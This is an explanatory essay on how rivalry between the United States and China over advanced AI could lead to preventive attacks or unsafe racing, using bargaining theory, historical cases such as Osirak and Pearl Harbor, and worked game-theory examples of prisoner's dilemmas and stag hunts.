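# Confidence-Building and Restraint Among States Developing Advanced AI

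## How rivalry over advanced AI could turn into conflict

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, from writing software to planning a military campaign. Researchers often call such a system artificial general intelligence, or AGI, although they disagree about the threshold. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd explain why the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, began a programme on AGI in 2023. They think AI that can substitute for human abilities is a credible technical possibility, and that a government that assumes otherwise will have no ideas ready if it arrives.

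A government that expects a rival to gain great power from advanced AI may want to wreck the rival's AI projects while it still can. It may also race so hard to get there first that it neglects safety and loses whatever trust it had abroad. Confidence-building and restraint are among the policies states could use to weaken both temptations. These policies may matter for more than avoiding war. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that humanity will realise the benefits of AI only if competing powers stay stable enough for people to build a world in which humans keep meaningful control over their lives.

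### Who leads, and what governments hope to gain

In late 2026, the United States leads China in advanced AI by several months. Epoch AI, an AI research group, combines many test results into a capabilities index. Since 2023, every model at the top of that index has come from an American developer, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. Dan Wang, writing for the Hoover Institution in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the gap at six to nine months.

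The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes for itself.

Some accounts nevertheless describe the two countries as level. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford University's annual AI Index, reported near parity, with a gap of 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models. A small gap in scores can be consistent with a lag of several months. In December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152 on Epoch AI's index, and DeepSeek-V3.2, released the same month, scored just under 145. That gap is less than 5 per cent, but Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap amounts to about half a year of progress.

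The United States and China produce far more notable AI models than any other country. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) credits American developers with 50 such models in 2025, Chinese developers with 30 and third-placed South Korean developers with five. Most writing on conflict over AI is therefore about these two countries, although much of the reasoning would apply to any pair of rivals.

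The American and Chinese governments have both published what they hope to gain from AI. In its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025, the White House declared a race for global dominance and predicted that the country with the largest AI industry would set the world's technical standards and gain wealth and security. President Trump wrote in the plan that breakthroughs in AI and similar technologies could "reshape the global balance of power" (excerpted in GovCIO, *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*). Breaking Defense, a military affairs outlet, read the plan as describing a winner-take-all contest with China as the main adversary. Chinese leaders framed technological dominance as a core national security goal in their five-year plan of March 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *China unveils five-year plan to 'dominate' AI, tech race* (2026). They also pledged "extraordinary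 measures" to make the country a global leader in AI (MIT FutureTech, *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI*, 2026).

Enthusiasts claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could give its owner military and cyber power that other states cannot resist, a working defence against nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and the means to manipulate a rival's politics. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, lists these claims without endorsing them in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for peace than what it can actually do, and some of those beliefs already go well beyond what has been measured. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, reports asking people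 in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough. None of them had a clear answer. They worried about Chinese strengths that, in her view, matter little at the frontier of AI. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips needed to use that power for computing.

### Three separate dangers

Deliberate attack is the most discussed danger. In a preventive attack, a state uses force or sabotage now because it expects to be weaker later. For example, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, years before Iraq could have built a nuclear weapon. In a preemptive attack, a state uses force because it believes the other side is about to strike, which was Israel's stated reason for destroying Egypt's air force on the ground in June 1967. Preemptive war may be lawful, but preventive war usually is not.

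Mueller thinks prevention is the more likely route to conflict over AI. He uses the word broadly, and the targets could include data centres, chip factories, power lines, the models themselves or the people who build them. The methods include missile strikes, cyberattacks, assassination, and sabotage so subtle that the victim may never find out who did it.

A state might strike a rival out of fear that the rival would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep that position. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 is the nearest modern case, but it did not give the United States that much power. The Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948 and tested its own bomb a year later. James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would give a state such an advantage either. He argues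 that a state with well-protected nuclear forces can hide and move them, use decoys, or deliver weapons by other routes, and that no attacker could test a disarming strike in advance. A lead in AI would therefore not enable anyone to conquer China or the United States. His argument is strong on what AI would make possible but less reassuring about how states would behave, because a leader who wrongly believes that a rival is about to escape nuclear retaliation has the same motive to strike as a leader who is right.

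War would badly harm both sides, but a commitment problem prevents them from making a deal to avoid it. A bargain that both would prefer to war fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it. A kidnapper who has become afraid and wants to free his hostage in return for silence faces the same problem. The hostage would gladly promise silence, but once free would have every reason to go to the police. Commitment problems are central to how political scientists who treat war as a failure of bargaining explain preventive war.

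None of this makes an attack probable. Mueller points out that rivalry over AI leads to war only if leaders first come to want to use force and deterrence then fails, and deterrence among major powers has a good record. Chinese leaders might also be content to let American firms reach AGI first, copy what they can, and try to put it to better use. They would then have reason to spy on the laboratories rather than bomb them.

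The second danger is that competition erodes safety, which can happen even if no one attacks anyone. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in Kreps and colleagues that fierce rivalry leads companies and countries to skimp on safety and security, and that commercial developers already do this. A firm that hurries today may ship a flawed consumer product, but hurrying with a far more capable system could lead to a catastrophic accident or the theft of a tool for cyberwar.

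Between states, a security dilemma feeds this competition. Steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, and they respond in kind. Before 1914, Britain and Germany built ever larger battleships on the theory that command of the sea would decide the economic survival of both, and each new ship gave the other side a reason to build another. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, compares this race with competition over AI. It adds that the shipbuilding industry encouraged the rivals, and that the debate drifted away from what either country needed for its security.

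A crisis could also begin with an accident or a misreading. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the collection, sees the main danger in the period before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend. A similar misreading occurred in September 1983, when a Soviet warning system misidentified sunlight on clouds as American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false.

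AI may leave less time for such judgements. In an interview for VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council described Chinese efforts to speed up military decisions with AI and warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on its recommendations. He also conceded that there are still no concrete scenarios in which an AI error triggers a war. Mueller goes further and argues that wars do not start by accident, because at some point a leader decides to fight. He finds strong historical evidence for this view. But an accident can force that decision on a leader who has little time and bad information.

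Each danger calls for a different remedy. To prevent a deliberate attack, a state has to change what the attacker expects to gain or lose. Reducing corner-cutting requires enforced safety standards and less pressure to hurry, since protecting a data centre from attack will not stop its owner from releasing an unsafe model. To avoid misreadings, states need information and quick ways to exchange it, but these would do little to stop a government that has read its position correctly and decided to strike.

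Reducing one danger can increase another. Kreps suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer because it would shorten the period of uncertainty, whereas Brundage sees speed itself as the hazard. Much depends on whether states would stay open with one another while racing at full speed. The pressure to hurry also gives developers reasons to hide their progress, which counts against Kreps's proposal.

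### Preparing, governing at home and reassuring

States can respond in three main ways. They can prepare, so that an attack on their AI industry would achieve little. They can build domestic competence, which is the ability to know, control and secure what their own AI developers do, and to put AI to good use. And they can reassure their rivals, above all through restraint, a commitment not to use superior AI to threaten a rival's survival. A state could make this commitment while still developing AI at full speed, if it found a way to make the promise believable.

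Deterrence takes two forms. Deterrence by preparedness uses defence, dispersal, redundancy and recovery to make an attack unlikely to succeed. For example, an extortionist has little reason to lock a company's files if the company has good offline backups. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when each kept enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other after absorbing a first strike.

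States can reassure one another through confidence-building measures (CBMs), which are steps such as notification, observation or a hotline that reduce misunderstanding without limiting anyone's forces. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after diplomatic messages had taken hours to get through during the Cuban missile crisis. Arms control goes further and sets agreed limits on what states may build, deploy or do, as five naval powers did in 1922 when they capped the tonnage of their battleships. Verification is how one state checks that another is keeping an agreement, instead of taking its word for it.

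Mueller offers a related classification, adapted from deterrence theory, of policies for averting preventive attacks on AI development. It sorts the policies by how they would change a prospective attacker's mind.

"Protect and preempt" makes an attack look unlikely to succeed. A state can intercept attacks, conceal its facilities or mislead the attacker about them, harden them, and keep spare capacity, including on allied soil. These measures work whatever the rival does next, so they do not depend on anyone believing a threat or a promise. However, the state pays most of the cost in advance, and an attacker can pick whichever weak point remains. A rival that risks almost nothing by attacking may also try even when the odds are poor. The policy also includes striking the rival's offensive capabilities first, which could start the war it is meant to avoid.

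Under a "threaten and respond" strategy, a state tries to deter attacks by threatening retaliation that would outweigh any gain. Retaliation in kind may not be enough, since a country that is losing the race might willingly accept damage to its own AI sector in exchange for damage to the leader's. Making the threat credible is harder. Few would doubt that the United States or China would respond to a large missile strike, but a threat of major retaliation is not believable for attacks below some uncertain threshold. Threats also do little to deter an attacker who expects to remain anonymous.

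"Reassure and reward" aims to make not attacking more attractive to a rival. Mueller cites Japan in 1941, whose leaders began a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and he can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly desperate if they faced decisive defeat in the race to AGI. The options include joint development, openness about intentions, and even leaving one's own AI infrastructure vulnerable so that the rival can still punish bad behaviour. He expects reputations to change slowly, and actions to outweigh words when the two conflict. Rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. A modest start would be a dialogue between the US and Chinese governments about shared risks, which they agreed to hold in September 2026 (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

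A state will probably combine all three approaches, but some of the measures conflict. It cannot shield its data centres completely and also leave them exposed to reassure rivals. Sharing technology may calm a rival while improving the rival's ability to attack. Other measures, such as spare capacity and the ability to trace a covert attack to whoever launched it, have few such side effects.

Domestic competence fits only partly into Mueller's categories. Securing laboratories against spies and saboteurs counts as protection, and Mueller warns that American firms, over which their government has limited influence, may resist the expense. The other parts of domestic competence do not fit, because the categories all describe ways to influence a foreign leader who is weighing an attack. There may be no such leader if a company releases a dangerous system or a government does not know what its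 own developers have built.

Mueller mentions that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control and use AGI that an American laboratory had built. Such doubt could make them less afraid of American domination and so less inclined to attack. It would also lower the value of any American promise of restraint, since a government cannot credibly promise how it will use a technology it does not control.

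## Preventive war: why a state might attack before a rival pulls ahead

War kills people and destroys wealth that the two sides could have divided. Suppose a strong state has an 80 per cent chance of conquering a province worth 100, and a war would cost each side 10. The strong state can expect 70 from fighting and its opponent 10. Any settlement that gives the strong state between 70 and 90 leaves both better off than a war would. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach such a settlement.

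One reason is that each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that it wants to hide or exaggerate. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had good intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. But Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had simply announced this, and Japan would have ruined its war plan by explaining it. Russia refused to compromise, and Japan went to war.

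The other reason is the commitment problem, which can cause war even when neither side has secrets. In the version Robert Powell (2006) describes, a state that is weak today but expects to become strong cannot credibly promise its rival a generous share of future benefits, so the rival fights while it still has the advantage.

Preventive war happens when power shifts more between one round of bargaining and the next than the two sides would save by staying at peace. For states that care enough about the future, Powell's condition is Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in the growing state's chance of winning a war and d is the fraction of the prize that a war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the shift has to exceed 25 percentage points. A sudden shift of 40 points would meet the condition, but four shifts of 10 points would not, because the two states could strike a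 new bargain after each one.

First place in a race to AGI may look like a prize that nobody can share. Powell argues that an indivisible prize does not by itself explain war. Two states could draw lots, weighted to match each side's chance of winning a war, and both would avoid the damage of fighting. But nobody can make the loser accept the result.

### A worked example

In this example, with purely illustrative numbers, states A and B have to divide a present worth 100 and a future worth 400. A is about to make a major advance in AI. B would win a war today with probability 0.5, but after A's advance that probability would fall to 0.1. The winner takes everything from then on, and a war reduces B's payoff by 10 whenever it happens.

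If B attacks today, it can expect 240 (half of 500, less the 10 that war costs it). If it keeps the peace, A can give it at most the whole 100 today. Later, B could expect only 30 from a war (a tenth of 400, less 10), and A has no reason to offer more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most 130 to B, so B attacks. If war also costs A 10, a binding agreement to split everything equally would have given each side 250, more than either can expect from fighting.

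The figure of 30 holds if A sets the terms later on. Powell puts the most that A can credibly promise a little higher, at the value of the future minus what A could get by fighting for it. A could expect 350 from a later war, so it could credibly leave B up to 50. That raises the value of peace to 150, still far below 240.

B's decision changes if any one of several numbers changes.

| One change to the example | Value to B of war now | Most B can expect from peace | B's choice |
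|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 130 | Attack |
| B's chance of winning today is 0.2 | 90 | 130 | Peace |
| A's advance cuts B's chance only to 0.4 | 240 | 250 | Peace |
| A can guarantee B 35 per cent of the future | 240 | 240 | Nothing to gain by attacking |
| The shift has only a 30 per cent chance of happening | 240 | 242 | Peace |
| War costs B 160 | 90 | 100 | Peace |

B would do equally well from war or peace if the probability of the shift were about 31 per cent. If the shift never comes, B keeps its even chance of victory and can expect 190 from the future instead of 30. The break-even cost of war is 150. At that cost, B could not credibly threaten to fight later, so peace would bring it only the 100 it receives today.

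Real governments can change each of these numbers. Strong defences reduce B's chance of success, and the prospect of retaliation increases the losses B expects from attacking. Better information may persuade B that the shift it fears is unlikely, but it could also confirm B's fears. A guarantee from A would also work, if A could find a way to give one.

The example also assumes that victory settles the matter permanently. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the standard account does not specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. This objection is especially strong for AI. A raid on a data centre takes far fewer resources than a war of conquest, but it leaves the victim with its scientists and its reasons to rebuild. B may face the same decision in two years, against an angrier opponent.

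Preemptive war follows a similar logic, but it arises from the advantage of striking first. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other not to shoot. No peaceful bargain between states will hold if striking first improves a side's prospects by more than the combined costs of war. Suppose A would win 70 per cent of the time if it struck first and 40 per cent if it struck second. If the prize is worth 100, striking first is worth 30 more to A, so no bargain will hold if the combined costs of war are 20. Fearon doubts that this alone often causes wars. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of striking first, they did not reason this way. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle.

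### The argument applied to AI

Oscar Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies Fearon's account to artificial superintelligence. He thinks a country that developed it alone would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that nobody could then hold it to its earlier promises. He argues that rivals could live with another state's superintelligence, and even profit from it, if they had a reliable guarantee about its use. They have no such guarantee, so he sees a strong self-interested case for attacking first. One reader, who said he had studied the question, put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10 per cent. Another expected advanced AI to look like a benign commercial product whose military uses would grow slowly, much as those of computers did.

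People who want their own country to win the race often accept the assumptions behind Delaney's argument, that superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage and that states rationally put their survival first. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that if these assumptions hold, an American race to build superintelligence risks a war between great powers.

The argument for a preventive attack over AI needs five premises:

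1. The shift in power will be large and fast.
2. The rival can see it coming.
3. An attack would stop it.
4. The attacker can bear the cost.
5. No promise about how the leader will use its power would be enough.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, offer a framework for testing most of these. Its four variables, as quoted in the AI research newsletter Import AI, are the character of the expected shift in power, how well preventive strategies would work, what they would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes both war and excessive demands by the rival. A state that expects tolerable relations with a stronger rival has little reason to attack it, however large the shift in power.

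Burdette and Demelash applied the framework to three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last. These conclusions are political judgements about what would follow if AI progress continued, not measured frequencies, so they do not include a numerical probability.

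Their most surprising finding is that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusion about preventive attacks in general. The worked example suggests one reason. Suppose A already has advanced AI and would win a war with probability 0.9, but expects B to catch up and reduce that probability to 0.5. On the same assumptions as before, war now is worth 440 to A and peace at most 290. A therefore gains at least 150 by attacking, compared with B's gain of 110 in the original case. Most discussion of preventive war over AI focuses on a desperate China striking American laboratories, but a confident leader defending its position may deserve as much attention.

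### How large and how fast

Fearon returned to the subject thirty years after his original article, in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues. He thinks AGI could free a state from the fear of nuclear retaliation only by enabling either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at nearly the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and the target could change its forces in response. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, for instance, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a port. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently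 in part because it worried about American missile defences.

Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. How much each side cares about the stakes then matters more than wealth or sophisticated weapons. North Korea's population is about 7 per cent of the United States' and 2 per cent of China's, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

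If Fearon is right, A's advance would leave B's later chance well above 0.1, at least where B's survival is at stake. In the worked example, B has no reason to attack if that chance stays above 0.375. But Fearon accepts that AGI could help a state seize marginal territory or fight countries without nuclear weapons, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A government might fight over serious losses like these even if it felt sure of its own survival.

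The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, extends the sceptical case to conventional war. Germany's plan for defeating France in 1940 could have ended in disaster if the Allies had recognised it sooner, even though its success looks like a triumph of superior strategy. A highly capable AI might identify the best gamble available but still be unable to remove the risk. In Ukraine, both sides have answered drones with jamming and simple nets, so an army that relied on AI would constantly need new equipment, and its manufacturing capacity would limit what it could do. Victory in battle also does not guarantee political control. The United States had far better forces than its opponents in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted.

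The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size, because states can renegotiate during a slow shift. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly and through many small steps. Some fields, such as biology and strategic decision-making, are too complicated for intelligence alone to yield quick results. Discoveries need validation, and factories need time to produce new goods. Different technical routes to superintelligence would make progress even more uneven. On this view, there will be no single moment when one state could dominate all others.

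The steady rise of Epoch AI's capabilities index since late 2024, with Chinese models following some months behind, fits Mazarr's account, but an index of test scores cannot show when a new capability will become useful in war. Jack Levy, who studies preventive war, argues that even a limited shift in power can trigger an attack if it crosses an important military threshold, the clearest example being the acquisition of nuclear weapons. Developing an AI system that could reliably disable an enemy's air defences might cross a comparable threshold, even if the system scored only slightly higher than the previous model on most tests.

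Economic growth could also shift power, but predictions of sudden economic dominance have little historical support. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) calls economic shifts that are both large and rapid "exceedingly rare". Advanced AI might break this pattern, since its enthusiasts expect it to be unlike any earlier technology, but a government should have more evidence than a forecast before starting a war on that basis.

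### What a rival can see, and what it believes

A state can attack preventively only if it notices the shift in time. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines whether China would. The institute expects Chinese intelligence services to follow American AI projects closely, because they are skilled and American developers are unlikely to have good enough security to keep them out. But it notes that many influential people in China doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. A government could therefore misjudge the importance of what its spies find.

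Much of the relevant information is hard to obtain from outside. Delaney notes that satellites can reveal the size of a data centre but not what its computers are doing. He expects the problem to grow if developers keep their best models for internal use.

*Known Unknowns* (2014), by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, explains how this kind of uncertainty can lead to war. A state that knows a rival will detect and attack its weapons programme has good reason not to start one, so perfect transparency should prevent war. If the state thinks it can hide the programme, it may be tempted to build the weapon before its rival can stop it. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro conclude that the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that are not arming. Their main case is the American invasion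 of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme.

The worked example shows how weak the evidence for an attack can be. B attacks when it believes the shift has a 32 per cent chance of happening. If its estimate is accurate, about two out of three such attacks will be mistakes.

The theory fits AI less well than it fits nuclear weapons. A threat of attack may persuade a government to abandon a bomb programme, but it is unlikely to make a whole country give up a technology with enormous civilian value. Commercial AI is also more public, which makes a complete surprise less likely. Uncertainty may even discourage an attack. Mazarr sees no obvious point in a rival's progress at which a government should strike, and a leader who cannot identify the decisive project may prefer to wait.

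Mazarr and Weisiger both accept Mueller's point, writing in Kreps and colleagues, that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more than the facts. Mazarr thinks most leaders will see that progress is gradual and be calmed by it, and he cites reports that Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. These experts expect a long competition in which using AI across the economy matters as much as having the best model.

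These attitudes are reassuring but could change quickly. Mueller advises the leading state not to exaggerate the military potential of AGI in front of a nervous rival. The American government would find this difficult, because AI companies are more vocal about AGI than it is and have a strong incentive to impress investors. The claims they make to raise money may also alarm Chinese military planners.

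Fearon is less worried that false confidence will lead to a deliberate nuclear first strike. He thinks few leaders would accept the risk, even if they believed AI had improved their odds. He thinks it more likely that two governments already in a crisis would each begin to fear that the other was about to strike.

### Whether an attack would work, and at what price

Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Mueller similarly thinks that crippling the American AI industry from the air would take far more than a few raids with low casualties. Destroying the computers would not necessarily destroy the models either. A company can store copies of a trained model in several places, and its engineers would still know how to build another.

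Covert sabotage would be less risky than open attack, but attacks small enough to conceal tend to do limited damage. An operation large enough to end a rival's AI programme could start a major war, while one small enough to avoid retaliation might gain only a few months. Supporters of mutual assured AI malfunction, a proposal to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, believe operations between these extremes could be useful.

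Between nuclear powers, the damage from escalation seems to be the strongest objection to attacking. In the worked example, B keeps the peace if the damage it would suffer in a war exceeds 150, which is less than a third of everything at stake. A nuclear war would do far more damage than that. To attack, B would have to believe either that A would not retaliate seriously or that its own survival was already in doubt.

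Nuclear weapons also make B less dependent on A's goodwill. Suppose A would suffer losses of 200 in a later war instead of 10. A could then expect only 160 from fighting for a future worth 400, so it would have no reason to fight over a bargain that left B 35 per cent of that future and A the remaining 260. It might still try to bargain B down by other means. The premise that no promise would be enough is strongest if A's AI can defeat nuclear retaliation, which is the capability Fearon doubts most.

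### The record of preventive attacks

Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 shows why unfavourable odds do not always prevent a war. That summer, the Roosevelt administration froze Japanese assets and cut off oil exports, on which Japan depended for most of its supply. Congress had also approved a huge expansion of the American navy, so the balance at sea was bound to worsen for Japan. Many Japanese leaders doubted that they could win a long war, but they thought their position would only deteriorate if they waited.

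The worked example can represent this situation with one further change. If B's chance of winning today is only 0.2, it normally stays at peace, because war is worth 90 to it and peace up to 130. But suppose A allows B only 20 of the 100 available today. Peace is then worth 50 to B, so war is the better choice despite the low chance of winning.

The attack on Pearl Harbor sank or damaged eight American battleships, but the aircraft carriers were elsewhere, and the navy eventually returned six of the battleships to service. The preventive attack gave Japan about six months of rapid conquest before its defeat at Midway, but it also made the United States, which was already hostile, determined to defeat Japan completely. By 1945 Japan had lost the war and its empire.

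Governments have often considered attacking a rival's nuclear programme and decided against it. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann favoured striking the Soviet Union before it could build up its forces, according to the online essay *AI and the Probability of Conflict*. American leaders were unwilling to accept the consequences. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations discussed action against China's programme before its first test in 1964, and the Clinton administration prepared options against North Korea in 1994 but feared a devastating war on the peninsula. All three rivals eventually acquired nuclear weapons, and the United States lived with a shift in power that some of its officials had thought intolerable.

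The states that did carry out attacks chose weaker targets, and their results varied. Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor in 1981 destroyed the building, but the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that it pushed Iraq into a larger and more secret effort to build a bomb. That effort continued until the Gulf War of 1991. Israel had more lasting success in 2007, when it destroyed a reactor that Syria is not known to have replaced. The Stuxnet computer worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon installed more.

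In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at months, while the Pentagon later spoke of up to two years. International inspectors lost track of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The attacks did great damage but did not settle the dispute, and Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again in February 2026.

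Syria's programme depended on a single reactor built with North Korean help. Iraq and Iran had many trained people and could start again. The American and Chinese AI industries look much more like the Iraqi and Iranian programmes, with many sites and deep expertise, and they have far more money. The supply of advanced chips is an exception, because one company's factories in Taiwan make most of them. Damage to those factories could slow AI development for years, but it would also hurt both the American and Chinese economies.

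Armed forces have already attacked data centres in wartime. Microsoft reported in *Defending Ukraine* (2022) that an early Russian cruise missile attack targeted a Ukrainian government data centre. Ukraine had recently changed its law so it could move government data to servers abroad, and its ministries kept working. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. Customers in the region lost services, and Amazon urged them to move their work elsewhere.

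Neither attack aimed to stop a rival from developing advanced AI, so both offer only indirect evidence about preventive war. Data centres are large, fixed buildings that missiles and drones can damage, but customers who keep copies of their data elsewhere can recover quickly. Training a frontier model is harder to move than a government's records because it needs huge numbers of chips working together. A well-chosen strike might therefore delay one developer by months. An attack would give a trailing state a lasting advantage only if it set back every leading developer for longer than they needed to rebuild.

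## Racing: why states that do not want war still compete dangerously

A government that does not want war, and would never bomb a rival's data centres, may still push its own developers to work faster than is safe because it fears what the rival could do with a lead. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that such fears are most dangerous when states cannot tell a rival's defensive preparations from offensive ones and attacking is easier than defending.

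A border fortress can defend its owner but cannot invade, so a state that spends its money on forts reassures its neighbours. A tank division can do both, and the neighbours have to guess which its owner intends. If attack also has the advantage, a wrong guess could be fatal, so each state wants stronger forces than its rival, which is impossible for both. Jervis thought this combination of ambiguous weapons and an advantage for attack was the most dangerous. If defence has the advantage, states may still arm out of suspicion, but both can feel safe.

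AI makes offence and defence hard to tell apart. A program that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair its own systems or break into someone else's. Sarah Kreps (in Kreps and colleagues) adds that progress in AI is hidden in datasets, private code and computing clusters, which outsiders cannot count the way they count missiles. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful that outsiders could distinguish a project to build superintelligence from civilian AI, because they expect it to need the very largest data centres. But companies also use their largest data centres to train models they sell to the public.

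Whether attack has the advantage depends on the field. Miles Brundage expects AI to make biological and cyber attacks much easier, perhaps before societies have built up their defences. Fearon's argument suggests that defence will keep its advantage between states with well-protected nuclear forces, because defence there means being able to retaliate. The United States and China seem to face the milder form of the dilemma where national survival is at stake, and a more severe form in cyberwar. But leaders who wrongly think AI will decide everything may still race as if they faced the severe form everywhere.

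### Two games that look alike

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race as a single choice. Each of two countries either develops AI at a careful pace or accelerates by neglecting safety, without knowing what the other will do. One of them reaches AGI first, but if either accelerates, both face the added danger.

Suppose that finishing first is worth 10 and finishing second is worth 2. A careful country has a 25 per cent chance of beating one that accelerates, and two countries that make the same choice have even chances. In each cell of the tables, the first number is A's expected payoff and the second is B's.

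| Danger costs each country 1 | B is careful | B accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| A accelerates | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

States A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get a payoff of 5, although each would have got 6 if neither had accelerated.

| Danger costs each country 3 | B is careful | B accelerates |
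|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| A accelerates | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Here A does best by copying B. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. No hunter wants to leave while the others stay, but one who expects the others to leave will leave first.

Reassurance can solve only the stag hunt in the second table. There, if A is certain that B will be careful, A does best by being careful too, with a payoff of 6 instead of 5. In the first table, the same certainty lets A get a payoff of 7 by cheating. The first game becomes the second when the loss from the danger exceeds what a country gains by accelerating alone. In this example the gain is 2, because accelerating adds 25 percentage points to the chance of winning a prize worth 8 more than second place.

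Partial trust can be enough. In the second table, A should be careful if it thinks there is at least a 67 per cent chance that B will be. If the harm from the danger were 10 instead of 3, a 20 per cent chance would be enough. Katzke and Futerman use this reasoning to argue that an agreement on superintelligence could survive imperfect monitoring. With their illustrative payoffs, a state would need only about 11 per cent confidence in its rival.

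This assumes both governments judge the danger alike. If Washington puts the danger at 1 and Beijing puts it at 3, Washington will accelerate regardless of what Beijing does, and Beijing's best reply is to accelerate as well. Evidence that persuaded American leaders of the danger might help, but Chinese promises would not.

States in a prisoner's dilemma need a way to catch and punish cheating. Abraham and colleagues also consider a race over many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and end the game. Suppose both countries promise to be careful, and each will accelerate permanently once it catches the other cheating. Ignoring profits made before AGI arrives, a country that cheats under the payoffs in the first table can expect 7 if AGI arrives before the cheating is detected and 5 if detection comes first, compared with 6 for keeping the promise. Cheating is therefore the better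 choice only if AGI is more likely than not to arrive before detection. An agreement could hold for years and then collapse as AGI came close, unless the two sides could detect violations faster.

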